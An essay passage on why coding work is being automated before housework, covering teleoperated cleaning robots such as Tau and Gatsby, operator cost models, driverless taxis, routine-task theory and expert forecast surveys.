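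The Sunday figures also limit the share of tokens that round-the-clock agents could use. Agents that worked at the same rate every day would use a seventh of their tokens, or 14.3%, on Sunday. Since Sunday accounts for 6.3% of all tokens, such agents could use at most 6.3/14.3, or 44%, of the total, even if people started no AI work on Sundays. In late 2025 the limit was 69%. If the AI work that people direct follows the same weekly pattern as their card spending, round-the-clock agents use almost none of the tokens.

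However, an agent that works alone may still be idle on Sundays. It might start whenever a customer reports a fault, and most business customers report faults on weekdays. Sunday's share can also fall while Sunday use grows, if weekday use grows faster. The data are therefore better evidence of when work begins than of how closely anyone checks it. They also do not show why people are still involved. Full automation may be too expensive, or firms may not have reorganised around agents yet.

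### Tau's operated robots

Tau began offering its cleaning service in late July 2026, by invitation only, at $30 for an hour with one robot. KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* lists vacuuming, wiping, scrubbing and tidying among its chores. The robots also empty the trash, but according to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*, they do not use ladders, work outdoors or handle biohazards, and an adult must stay home for the whole visit. One customer told Min (2026), in *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home*, that there was time to read or work while the robot cleaned the toilet.

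Maxam (2026), in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*, reported on 3 December that Tau usually sends two robots, each with its own operator. The operators are Tau employees in San Francisco who steer the robots while software helps with balance and motor control. Tau's chief executive, Alexander Koch, said in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* that the robots did not know how to climb stairs or where to vacuum. In November another cofounder, Cornelia Weinzierl, said that they could vacuum and mop without human help. If so, the operators have less to do, but Tau still pays them for the whole visit.

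Reliability was still uneven in the autumn. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026) describes two visits to a reporter's home. On the first, the robot struggled on the building's front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left early. Weinzierl said heat had shut down the operator's equipment, and Tau did not charge for the visit. The second went better, but the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over.

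By then Tau was charging $60 for a weekly visit from two robots, or $100 for a single visit. It had cleaned more than 50 homes in its first month and completed about 200 cleanings by early November. At $100 each, 200 cleanings would have brought in $20,000, less than the $50,000 it costs Tau to make one robot.

The robots may also save customers less than their hourly price suggests. Tau admits that they are slower than a human cleaner. At $30 an hour, a robot that takes twice as long costs $60 for work a person could do in an hour, compared with $44 from the cleaning company in the earlier example. To match that price, the robot can take at most about one and a half times as long as the cleaner.

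Tau may also find it hard to build more robots. It uses bodies made by the Chinese manufacturer Unitree and adds its own cameras, claws and onboard computer. In the week the service started, the US Federal Communications Commission barred new imports of Chinese-made humanoids because of security flaws. Tau can keep using the robots it has, but PYMNTS questions how it will import more.

### Gatsby's first cleaning

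Gatsby (2026) announced that on 14 May it had carried out the first cleaning by a humanoid robot for a US consumer, in the San Francisco apartment of a customer chosen at random from its waitlist. It charges $150 per visit, whatever the size of the apartment. A visit includes washing dishes, wiping surfaces, scrubbing floors, making the bed and folding laundry, and takes about three hours, according to KG95's *Who's Ready for a Robot Housekeeper?* (2026). The price is therefore about $50 an hour. The robot is a Unitree G1, according to The Rundown Robotics. Unitree's humanoids sold for an average of about $25,000 in 2025.

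Press reports differed on whether the robot had worked alone. Early ones suggested that it had, and 106.7 WLLZ's *Humanoid Cleaning Robot Takes First Step Toward Replacing Housekeepers* (2026) attributed this claim to Gatsby. *Humanoid robot rental service does the housework for €130* (Woodward, 2026) called the robot autonomous, and PYMNTS later wrote that the service had no live human operator. But KG95 reported that human operators could log in remotely to help the robot. Gatsby's claim that no human cleaner was physically present would be true even if someone had steered the robot remotely throughout.

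Tests of other robots also make the stronger claim doubtful. *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean* (Hart, 2026) reports that in Figure's 30-home test four months later, the robot completed 56% of its trials overall but only 40% of those that involved tidying toys. If Gatsby's robot had an independent 56% chance of completing each of its five chores, it would finish all five without help on about one visit in 18. Gatsby's robot might have been better at those chores than Figure's, or had an easy apartment, but one cleaning isn't enough to show that. Outsiders would need to know how often operators stepped in and for how long.

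It is unclear whether Gatsby still offers the service. On his personal website, its founder, Aron Frishberg, describes its apartment visits in the present tense in one place and in the past tense in another. The $150 fee is therefore evidence that at least one customer agreed to pay for a robot cleaning, but not that the company can provide cleanings regularly at that price.

### NEO in homes and Weave in laundromats

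The case for 1X's NEO depends even more on how well the robot works after delivery, because the household buys or leases it instead of paying for a visit. Fortune (2025) reported that NEO did none of its tasks autonomously when a Wall Street Journal reporter tested it before deliveries began. Sandoval (2026), in *Humanoid home robots are on the market*, reported in March that a 1X employee wearing a virtual reality headset still had to take over for tricky tasks. The following month, 1X said that its California factory had begun full-scale production and could make up to 10,000 robots a year, according to longform.social. There seem to be no public measurements of how much housework NEO does alone in customers' homes.

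1X could spend more on remote help for a leased NEO than it collects from the lease. Suppose the robot works five hours a day, enough to do all the cleaning and laundry for two adults at a fifth of human speed. If it needs help 20% of the time from an operator who costs $25 an hour, 1X spends about $760 a month and collects $499. For 10,000 robots, the company would need 1,250 operators working eight-hour shifts every day. If the robots needed help only 4% of the time, the monthly cost of help per robot would fall to about $152.

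Weave has chosen a narrower job, folding clothes. BBC's *Eggie, Neo, Isaac and Memo are domestic robots* reports that the company has seven stationary robots around San Francisco, and each takes about 90 seconds to fold a T-shirt. Recordings from this work have reduced the need for remote specialists. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's data to its model's general training, missed grasps fell by 42% and remote interventions by 50%.

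A robot that takes 90 seconds per shirt folds 40 an hour. If it needs remote help from a $25-an-hour specialist 8% of the time, in line with the 92% autonomy reported for Weave's robot, that help costs $2 an hour, or 5 cents a shirt. A person who earns the same hourly wage and folds five times as fast as the robot costs 12.5 cents a shirt. The robot therefore saves money if its body, repairs and software cost less than $3 an hour, or $30,000 over 10,000 hours of work. A laundromat can keep it busy for that long, and a shirt can wait on the table until a specialist is free.

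### How many robots one operator must serve

A remote operator cleans homes from an office and does not have to travel between customers, but someone has to deliver the robots. Tau takes them to homes by minivan. The service can save money only if the robot works faster than a person, the operator earns less than a local cleaner, or each operator handles several robots.

Suppose a robot takes s hours to do what a cleaner does in one. Each hour of the robot's work costs m for the machine, and an operator who costs o per hour serves n robots. If the cleaner charges h per hour, the robot is cheaper when

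s(o/n + m) < h,

which means that

n > so/(h − sm).

If h is no greater than sm, the machine alone costs at least as much as the cleaner, so robots cannot save money however many share an operator. The table assumes a $50,000 robot lasts for 10,000 hours of work, so m is $5 an hour. An operator costs $25 an hour in the United States or $8 in a hypothetical low-wage country. A break-even number below one means the robot saves money even with its own full-time operator.

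| Robot's time compared with a cleaner's | US operator, cleaner at $44 | Low-wage operator, cleaner at $44 | US operator, cleaner at $33 | Low-wage operator, cleaner at $33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2 times as long | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 5 times as long | 6.6 | 2.1 | 15.6 | 5.0 |

Tau's operators work in San Francisco, so the low-wage figures do not apply to it. But those figures suggest that remote operation could spread before robots become very autonomous, if customers accept being watched by someone abroad and the connection is fast enough for safe control. The robots would then automate little of the cleaning but allow people to do it from another country.

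A service that visits homes also has to pay for transport, booking and supplies. If these add $10 to each robot hour and a robot takes twice as long as a cleaner, each US operator has to run 3.6 robots to compete with the $44 price, instead of the 1.5 needed without these expenses. If the robot takes five times as long, the service can't compete however many robots each operator runs, because the machine and its other expenses cost $75 for each hour of human work replaced, even before the operator's wage.

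If every robot needs help 8% of the time, one person could in theory serve 12 robots, but two or more of them would need help at the same moment about 25% of the time. With seven robots, this would happen about 10% of the time. A large company could reduce the resulting delays by having a pool of operators answer calls from all its robots, though delays would still matter more for a robot holding a hot pan than for one holding a shirt.

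### What sales can show

A sale shows that the customer valued the work at least as much as the price, but only the seller's accounts can show whether the price covered the cost. This matters for coding agents too, because providers may be selling tokens cheaply to win customers. But in the earlier example of an hour's programming, doubling the price of tokens would raise the cost per accepted result from $47.20 to $54.40, still less than half the cost of doing the task by hand. Firms that use coding agents productively would therefore have good reason to keep paying if providers had to raise prices to cover their costs.

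Tau does much worse on the same test. It charges $30 for a robot hour, and the operator costs $25 and the machine $5, which leaves nothing for transport or support staff. The $5 figure also holds only if its robots run for thousands more hours than they have so far. If Tau doubled its price to $60, a robot working at half a person's speed would cost $120 for the cleaning a person does in an hour. A waiting list for a small, invitation-only service at the current price does not show that customers would pay that much.

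Tau also has a reason to sell below cost, because it records every visit as training data. A company that would otherwise pay an operator $25 an hour to practise in a laboratory can instead collect $30 from a customer. PYMNTS reports that robotics companies spend more than $100 million a year on real-world data from specialist firms. Yet 200 hour-long visits with two robots would yield only 400 hours of recordings, while Generalist AI was adding 10,000 hours a week in late 2025. Tau's recordings may be more useful per hour because they come from lived-in homes, but the business is still too small to collect enough of them to matter much.

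Some customers may be paying for novelty. AGIBOT, a Chinese robot maker, started renting out humanoids with an operator from about $517 a day. It received more than 5,500 orders in three months, but customers wanted the robots for corporate parties, shop promotions and live video rather than chores. Tau may also attract people who would not otherwise have paid for cleaning. Humanoid.guide's *Tau Robotics offers humanoid cleaning service in San Francisco* reports that Koch describes them as part of the target market. Sales to these customers would reduce unpaid housework, or get more cleaning done, without replacing a paid cleaner.

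Repeat visits at a price that covers Tau's costs would be much stronger evidence, as would a fall in the operator time needed for each robot hour. Koch expects to phase out the operators around 2028 or 2029 and wants to reach 1,000 cleanings a week in San Francisco by 2027. If each of those cleanings used two robots for an hour, with one operator per robot, Tau would need about 50 full-time operators.

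## Physical work that was automated before office work

Tau's cleaning robots still need one operator each, but machines took over other physical work long before they could do office work. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) traces programmed machines back to the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns by following instructions on punched cards. Later in the nineteenth century, new technology increased the demand for people to process routine information, and the number of clerks rose rapidly. Mental work is therefore not always automated before physical work, but software engineering could still be automated before housework if homes lack something that made the earlier cases possible.

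### Appliances that changed the task

A washing machine tumbles a whole load in soapy water inside a closed drum, so unlike a person at a washboard, it doesn't have to recognise a sock or find a sleeve. A dishwasher sprays hot water over every plate at once. Both almost always work, rarely break anything and can run unattended. People still do the work that involves handling one item at a time, such as sorting, loading, folding and putting away. Household robots are largely an attempt to automate these remaining tasks.

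These appliances are cheap enough to pay for themselves despite being idle most of the time. Suppose a washing machine costs $800, lasts ten years and does five loads a week. Each load costs 31 cents, plus water and electricity. If a load saves half an hour of washing by hand, the machine costs 62 cents per hour saved. A leased NEO that replaces ten hours of work a week costs about $11.50 per hour saved.

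Housework hours fell less than one might expect. According to Invention & Technology's *Less Work For Mother?*, small studies from the early twentieth century found that the average American housewife did 50 to 60 hours of unpaid work a week, and housewives in 1960, 1970 and 1980 still did about as much. *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States* (Ramey, 2009) estimates that the weekly hours of all prime-age women fell by about six between 1900 and 1965 and by another 12 by 2005, while prime-age men's hours rose by 13 over the whole period. The two findings about women are compatible because far more women had paid jobs by 2005, and employed women do less housework than full-time housewives.

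Whether time spent on housework fell also depends on what counts as housework. Daminger notes in *Housewives rescued from washing-day drudgery* that women clearly spent less time cooking, washing dishes and doing laundry. On Ramey's broader measure, which includes shopping, family finances and care, the average person did two more hours of housework by the end of the century.

According to NBER's *Hours Spent in Homemaking Have Changed Little This Century*, a summary of Ramey's research, servants added about ten hours of housework a week to middle- and upper-income households in 1900. Appliances may have replaced those hours. Poorer families had lived in small homes, eaten ready-made food such as bakery bread and sausages, and often gone without clean clothes, so they did more housework as they grew richer. Suppose a load of washing takes four hours by hand, or one hour of attention with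 a machine. A family that switches to a machine and goes from one load a week to four saves no time, but has four times as much clean clothing. A household robot might likewise produce tidier homes instead of free time, and surveys of hours spent on housework would then understate how much work it did.

### Routine and non-routine tasks

In Autor and colleagues' theory, whether computers take over a task depends on whether it is routine, not on whether it is physical or mental. A task is routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules. Moving a windshield into place on an assembly line is routine, and so is much of what bookkeepers and telephone operators used to do. A task is non-routine if nobody understands the rules well enough to program them. Driving through city traffic is a physical example, and forming a persuasive argument is a mental one.

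In their model, output is

Q = (L_R + C)^(1 − β) × L_N^β,

where L_R is routine labour, L_N is non-routine labour, C is computer capital and β is the weight of non-routine work. Computers and routine workers are interchangeable, so a routine worker can earn no more than the price of a computer that does the same work. Restrepo later applied the same reasoning to all bottleneck work. As computers get cheaper, firms use more of them, and each hour of non-routine work becomes more valuable.

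US data from 1960 to 1998 fit this well. Routine work, both mental and physical, made up a shrinking share of labour from the 1970s, while the share spent on problem-solving and communication grew. The shifts were concentrated in industries that adopted computers quickly, and were negligible in the 1960s, before most firms had computers. Autor and colleagues estimated that the model could explain about 60% of the growth in relative demand for college graduates between 1970 and 1998.

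Language models contradicted the theory's prediction about non-routine mental work. Autor and colleagues had identified the need for explicit instructions as the main obstacle to automating such work, but a language model learns from examples, so nobody has to write down how to find a bug. Software engineering consists mostly of solving problems and communicating, so under their 2003 theory, computers should have made engineers more valuable without replacing them. Coding agents can now do much of that work, although they remain weaker at tasks that depend on judgment. Autor and colleagues did allow for this change, writing only that these tasks did not "yet" lend themselves to computers.

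Driverless taxis have since automated a non-routine physical task too. Cleaning a kitchen is just as non-routine, but no machine can do the whole job, so the distinction between routine and non-routine work no longer separates what machines can do from what they cannot. Two of the paper's footnotes have held up better. According to one, which cites the economist Herbert Simon, controlling the environment can substitute for flexibility in the machine. According to the other, a machine need not copy everything a person does. Cash machines replaced much of a bank teller's work without being able to verify a signature or make conversation.

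### Factories, warehouses and mines

Factories control the environment most thoroughly. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counted 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, including more than 600,000 installed that year. The world average is 152 robots for every 10,000 employees. Most of these robots follow a fixed script. In an example from Rivière and Denain, an arm welds the same joint on thousands of car frames.

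Amazon's Vulcan handles more varied items. It is a fixed arm that takes items from storage pods and stows them in compartments, and can adjust its grip for a book, a bottle or a bag of sweets. It works at close to human speed in an area without people, and calls for help when it cannot handle an item. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that robots in such warehouses succeed more than 99% of the time, possibly 99.9%. At that rate, a robot that picks 200 items an hour fails at most twice an hour, and somebody already in the building can deal with the failures. Most of Amazon's million or more other robots have little autonomy.

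Boston Dynamics' Stretch works alone only while it is unloading, and an employee has to bring it to the right container. Figure has tried its humanoid on a similarly narrow job, sorting packages on a conveyor belt. In an hour-long demonstration it was about 95% accurate but four times slower than an average worker. Rivière and Denain conclude that a human shape is rarely the best one for industrial work.

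The setting can make a task easier or harder to automate even when the skill required is nearly the same. The Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoids insert connectors into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability, even though the attached cables twist and sag. These robots work on the same kind of pack each time, and its connectors are easy to reach. No robot has attempted to connect all the cables inside a desktop computer's case, where space is tight and the view is poor.

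Other robots need little control over their surroundings because small errors do no harm. Caterpillar and Komatsu have deployed thousands of driverless trucks that haul material around remote mines almost continuously. The market for robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers is about $10 billion, and Rivière and Denain expect it to double in five years. A vacuum cleaner that misses a patch of carpet can clean it the next day. Manufacturers shipped nearly 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, of which 117,000 were for transport and logistics.

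### Driverless taxis

Driving people through a city is a much harder test, because a serious error can kill someone. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, was testing cars on public roads in 2009. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix 11 years later, in 2020. Holson told Scientific American that he couldn't buy a ride until 2024.

Growth since then has been fast. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, puts the fleet at about 4,000 cars in 15 US cities, providing more than half a million paid rides a week. That is about 18 rides per car per day.

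Frequent use makes an expensive robotaxi affordable. According to The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break*, Morgan Stanley estimates that Waymo's newest model costs about $125,000, down from $200,000 for the previous model. If a car lasts five years at 18 rides a day, that cost comes to $3.80 per ride. A household that bought the same car for two trips a day would pay $34 per trip. The basic vehicle and its driving hardware reportedly cost less than $58,000 together, so more than half of the estimate must cover other expenses, perhaps including assembly and testing.

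Waymo could still use its cars more efficiently. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that the cars drove 47.9% of their California miles without a passenger in the third quarter of 2026, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Remote staff helped stopped cars about 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, with or without a passenger, so empty driving also takes staff time.

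Remote staff nevertheless add little to the cost of a ride. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 of them were on duty at any time in February, for 3,000 cars and 400,000 rides a week. That is 1.8 minutes of staff time per ride, or 74 cents at $25 an hour. Waymo has one staff member on duty for every 43 cars, whereas Tau has one operator per robot. Waymo needs fewer people because its staff answer the cars' requests for advice, which the cars can reject, and do not drive.

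Seven driverless-vehicle companies answered questions about their remote staff for *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), but all refused to disclose how often those staff step in. Hubbard's figures from the California regulator partly fill this gap for Waymo, at about four stops per 100 rides. If that rate had applied to the whole fleet in February, 44 minutes of staff time would have been available for each stop. Most stops presumably take far less, so either the staff spend much of their time waiting or the count leaves out other kinds of help. Remote staff can also give wrong advice. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

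The cars had 201 collisions in California that quarter, counting any contact however minor, or one for every 166,000 miles. They can be this reliable partly because driving is physically simpler than housework. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be 10 centimetres off when crossing a room but not when grasping a glass. Most chores consist of touching things, which a driver tries to avoid. A car can also usually pull over and wait for advice if its software can't work out what to do, but a robot holding a hot pan cannot safely stop and wait.

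Waymo makes driving easier to automate by choosing where and when its cars operate. It stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026, and suspended service in five cities after a software update failed to keep its cars out of standing water. Passengers could take another taxi in the meantime. Waymo still relies on people to vacuum the cars and plug them in to charge.

It is not clear that Waymo's rides cost less to provide than those of human drivers. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo had revenue of $372 million and an operating loss of $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet does not report Waymo's share of these figures. If Waymo accounted for half of the loss, it lost about $160 per ride on some 6.5 million rides. Much of that loss probably came from spending on development and expansion.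 With five times as many rides and the same total loss, Waymo would lose about $32 per ride. Taxi driving therefore meets the technical definition of automation within Waymo's service areas, and passengers are adopting the service, but it has not been shown to meet the cost definition.

### What a home lacks

Rivière and Denain conclude that robots succeed where the setting is controlled or forgiving. In most of these cases the task is also narrow, and in many the machine runs for much of the day. The table compares these cases with a coding agent and a general household robot.

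| Machine | Controlled or forgiving setting | Heavy use | Narrow task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory arm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Warehouse robot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Driverless mining truck | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Driverless taxi | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Washing machine | Yes | No | Yes |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Yes | No | Yes |
| Coding agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| General household robot | No | Only if it does most chores | No |

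Coding agents work in a controlled setting, as factory arms do, because a programmer can copy the files, run tests and undo mistakes. Automation does not require heavy use if the machine is cheap, and it does not require a narrow task, since coding agents do many kinds of work. A controlled setting explains the order of automation better than a division between mental and physical work, and it also accounts for the factory arm, which the argument from evolution does not.

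However, almost any success could be explained this way in hindsight. Few people in 2009 would have called San Francisco's streets forgiving. CATL's battery packs are better evidence because they allow a comparison between similar tasks in different settings.

Conditions in a home also vary from chore to chore. Floors are flat and mistakes there are usually harmless, so robot vacuum cleaners arrived decades before anything that could clear a table. A kitchen counter holds different objects every day, some of them sharp, hot or fragile.

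Special-purpose appliances could again come first where they avoid the need to handle items one at a time. For example, a household with two dishwashers can take clean dishes from one and put dirty ones in the other, so nobody has to put clean dishes away in cupboards. This requires kitchen space for a second dishwasher but no robotics. If unloading takes five minutes a day and the second machine costs $800 and lasts ten years, the machine costs $2.63 per hour saved.

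Folding clothes is less promising for a household appliance. The clothes arrive in a heap, and a folding machine has to find the edges of each one, which requires much of the same vision and dexterity as a general robot. Tidying a living room is also difficult because the objects are scattered around the home. Households can send laundry out, as Weave's customers do, but tidying has to be done in the home.

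Each chore that an appliance takes over weakens the case for buying a general robot. A leased NEO that did all 17 hours of a couple's weekly chores would cost $6.77 per hour of chores it replaced. If cheaper machines had already taken over five of those hours, the cost would rise to $9.60 per hour, and the robot would be left with the chores that are hardest to automate.

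## Expert forecasts of the order of automation

In mid-2016, AI researchers expected robots to fold laundry before machines could write simple programs. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Their combined answers gave laundry folding an even chance of becoming feasible within 5.6 years, or by about the start of 2022. For writing short Python programs, the figure was 8.2 years, or mid-2024.

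The laundry task was to fold clothes as well and as fast as a typical clothing store employee. The Python task was to write clear code for simple jobs such as sorting a list, given a description and a few examples. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to, so the answers are about technical feasibility, not cost or adoption. Only about 30 researchers answered each question, so chance may explain part of the 2.6-year gap.

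### How the answers changed

The expected date for automating laundry kept moving back. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey in which the median answer was five more years, though only three people in that part of the sample answered. The research group AI Impacts repeated the 2016 questions in 2022 and again in October 2023, when 2,778 researchers took part and about 250 answered each question.

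*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, found that the forecast order had partly reversed by 2023. Simple Python code now had the earliest date of all 39 tasks. The surveyed researchers gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could, given only a specification, build a website that takes payments. They expected laundry later, and finding and patching a security flaw in widely used software later still, though all of these dates fell within ten years.

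The researchers had seen ChatGPT by then, so the new order partly reflects what had already happened. Even so, their forecasts lagged behind AI's progress. In 2022 they expected AI to write simple Python code by around 2027, and in 2023 by around 2025, although it could arguably do so by early 2023.

For larger pieces of work, the researchers still expected physical work to be automated first. A preprint of the same paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), gives forecasts of 17 years for installing the electrical wiring in a new house and 19 for doing a machine learning study and writing it up for a leading conference. When AI Impacts asked which occupation would be among the last that machines could fully take over, the most common answers were computer and mathematical jobs. Researchers may know the difficulties of their own work better than those of electrical work or cleaning.

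### What the wording did

Half of the researchers named the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The others gave probabilities for fixed dates. When asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the first group gave a 50% chance within 17 years and the second within 34. AI Impacts used both wordings for every task and gave them equal weight, so the difference in wording should not bias the comparison between laundry and code.

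The surveys are also harder to apply to whole jobs, because the forecasts depended on whether the question was about tasks or occupations. When AI Impacts asked about all tasks, the combined date was 2047. When it asked about all occupations, the date was 2116, even though a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. It asked separately about only four occupations: truck driver, retail salesperson, surgeon and AI researcher. Folding laundry is one step of one chore, and building a payment site is one project, so the answers do not show when researchers expected machines to take over all of housework or software engineering.

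The 2023 results are also old, given how quickly coding agents change. AI Impacts ran another round of the survey in 2024, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* still listed the results as coming soon.

### Scoring the 2016 forecasts

Levermore (2023) checked whether, by February 2023, AI systems had publicly achieved each of the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey. The table gives the median answers from researchers who named years for fixed probabilities, so its figures differ slightly from the combined ones.

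| Task | Years to a 10% chance | Years to a 50% chance | Years to a 90% chance | Achieved by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code | 3 | 10 | 20 | Yes |
| Fold laundry | 2 | 5.5 | 10 | No |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 5 | 10 | 15 | No |
| Beat the fastest people over 5 km on two legs | 5 | 10 | 20 | No |

The median researcher thus gave robots a 90% chance of meeting the laundry-folding standard by mid-2026. Weave's robots still take about 90 seconds to fold a T-shirt, so robots probably had not met it by then.

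Levermore scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have done worse if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner or later, and shuffling their dates among the tasks raised the score to 0.31, so they had some idea of both the general pace and the order. The writer Scott Alexander judged them more favourably in *Through a Glass Darkly*, crediting them with predicting the AI revolution when nobody else did.

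Levermore judged that text generation and coding had advanced faster than the researchers expected, and robotics and game playing more slowly. Levermore's method counted laundry as a 50% forecast and Python as a 10% forecast, because the researchers' 50% date for Python had not yet arrived. The squared error was therefore (0.5 − 0)², or 0.25, for laundry and (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81, for Python. Drawing a straight line between the 10% and 50% dates would put Python at about 24% and reduce its error to 0.57, still more than twice that for laundry. On this measure, the researchers' larger mistake was to underestimate progress in coding.

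### Chores and care

AI Impacts asked about only one household chore. *The future(s) of unpaid work* (Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 29 AI experts in the UK and 36 in Japan about 17 kinds of housework and care. The experts estimated how much of the time people spend on each task could be automated within five and ten years.

The University of Oxford's *40% of time spent on mundane chores could be automated* (2023) reports that experts, on average, expected 39% of the time spent on household tasks to be automatable within ten years. The forecast was highest for grocery shopping, at nearly 60%, and lowest for physical childcare, at 21%. Care as a whole averaged 28%. Much of care is teaching or accompanying a child, which a parent might not want a machine to do even if it could. The forecast for shopping was probably high because households can order online, but that shifts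 much of the work to a paid picker and driver instead of automating it.

*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, dates the answers to 2020 and 2021 and points out that they are hard to interpret. The experts' figure of 47% for washing dishes could mean that a machine will do about half of the work in every home, or that there is roughly an even chance of a machine that does all of it. The first outcome would help a household much less, because someone would still have to scrape and load every plate.

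The forecasts also varied with the experts' gender and country. British men were more optimistic than British women, and Japanese men less optimistic than Japanese women, according to Scimex's *AI could help us cut down 39% of our chores* (2023). Lehdonvirta and colleagues link the Japanese men's pessimism to the unequal division of housework in Japan. Each of the four groups was small, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

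If two adults spend 17 hours a week on food, cleaning and laundry, a 39% saving would be 6.6 hours, almost as much as they would save if a robot did all their cleaning and laundry. By late 2026, more than half of the forecast's ten years had passed, and no household robot on sale was known to save close to that much time without remote help. The forecast now looks too optimistic, unless progress is much faster over the next four or five years. It doesn't cover whether household tasks will be automated before or after software engineering, because the experts considered only unpaid work.

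### Two older forecasts

In 2013, Frey and Osborne estimated the chance that computers could take over each of 702 US occupations, perhaps within a decade or two. They put the chance at 69% for maids and housekeeping cleaners, 96% for restaurant cooks, and 4% for developers of application software. Two decades have not yet passed, but so far machines have taken on far more of the developers' work than of the cleaners', largely because language models learn from examples instead of written rules.

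The psychologist Steven Pinker did better with a simpler argument. In *The Language Instinct* (1994), he applied Moravec's paradox to jobs and predicted that machines would threaten stock analysts, petrochemical engineers and parole board members, while gardeners, receptionists and cooks would be safe for decades. People still do nearly all gardening and cooking, though machines now mow some lawns. The prediction was weakest for receptionists, because websites and phone menus could reduce their work by handling routine requests and passing the rest to a person. If nine in ten callers want something routine, a firm can save most of the labour with software that cannot handle the tenth call at all.

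Partial automation of that kind is less useful for a household robot. A receptionist at a desk can take the one call in ten that the software cannot handle, but when a robot cannot finish a chore, somebody has to finish it in person or remotely.

### Current forecasts for home robots

Benjie Holson, who designed the household challenges, used to think that home robots were at least 15 years away and now thinks they are at least six years away, Scientific American reported in 2026. That would mean 2032 at the earliest. Holson had expected it to take much longer for a robot to do anything useful in a human space, even as a demonstration. Reliability and safety are the remaining problems. A two-legged robot that starts to fall has to throw a leg forward hard enough to hurt someone, and it falls over if it loses power, so Holson prefers a wheeled base with arms. Makers of humanoids seem to hope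 that their robots will be valuable enough for society to tolerate the danger, as it does with cars.

Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence is more optimistic. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025, he gave 2030 as his median estimate for robots that can run a household by themselves, arguing that robots will improve from their own experience once they are useful enough to deploy. Ken Goldberg has suggested a decade or more, because training data is scarce. Both have a commercial interest in their view, since Levine's company sells general models and Goldberg's company, Ambi Robotics, built its business on a narrow task.

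Forecasts by people outside robotics companies fall between these dates or a little later. The Forum post cites a forecast from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, of mid-2032 for a reliable, general household robot. It also cites Adam Jonas, a Morgan Stanley analyst known for optimism about robots, who expects a general-purpose humanoid for chores to take about another decade because both the hardware and the AI models have to improve. These forecasters are not all predicting the same thing, since a robot that can run a home alone has to do more than one that is reliable at a list of chores. Either kind of robot could meet its forecast and still be expensive.

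### Which way recent errors ran

Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too cautious. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

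Experts also underestimated progress in programming. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* expected the best model to solve 14% of the hard problems on a programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 solved 33% of one set of those problems soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median forecast. The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower.

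People who already expected fast progress made smaller errors. Many participants in the survey analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* thought human-level AI was fairly close. Their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks but too low on revenue, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Superforecasters also underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Customers adopted the software faster than forecasters expected, and the models also improved faster than expected.

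### Whether robots will also beat the forecasts

The 2016 researchers and the housework experts expected too much of robots, but Holson expected too little of those that attempted the household challenges. Different standards for success explain much of this difference. Holson's challenges required one success on video, whereas the 2016 laundry question required the speed and quality of a shop employee. Forecasters seem to have been too pessimistic about when a robot would manage a new task once, and too optimistic about when it would do an ordinary one quickly and well.

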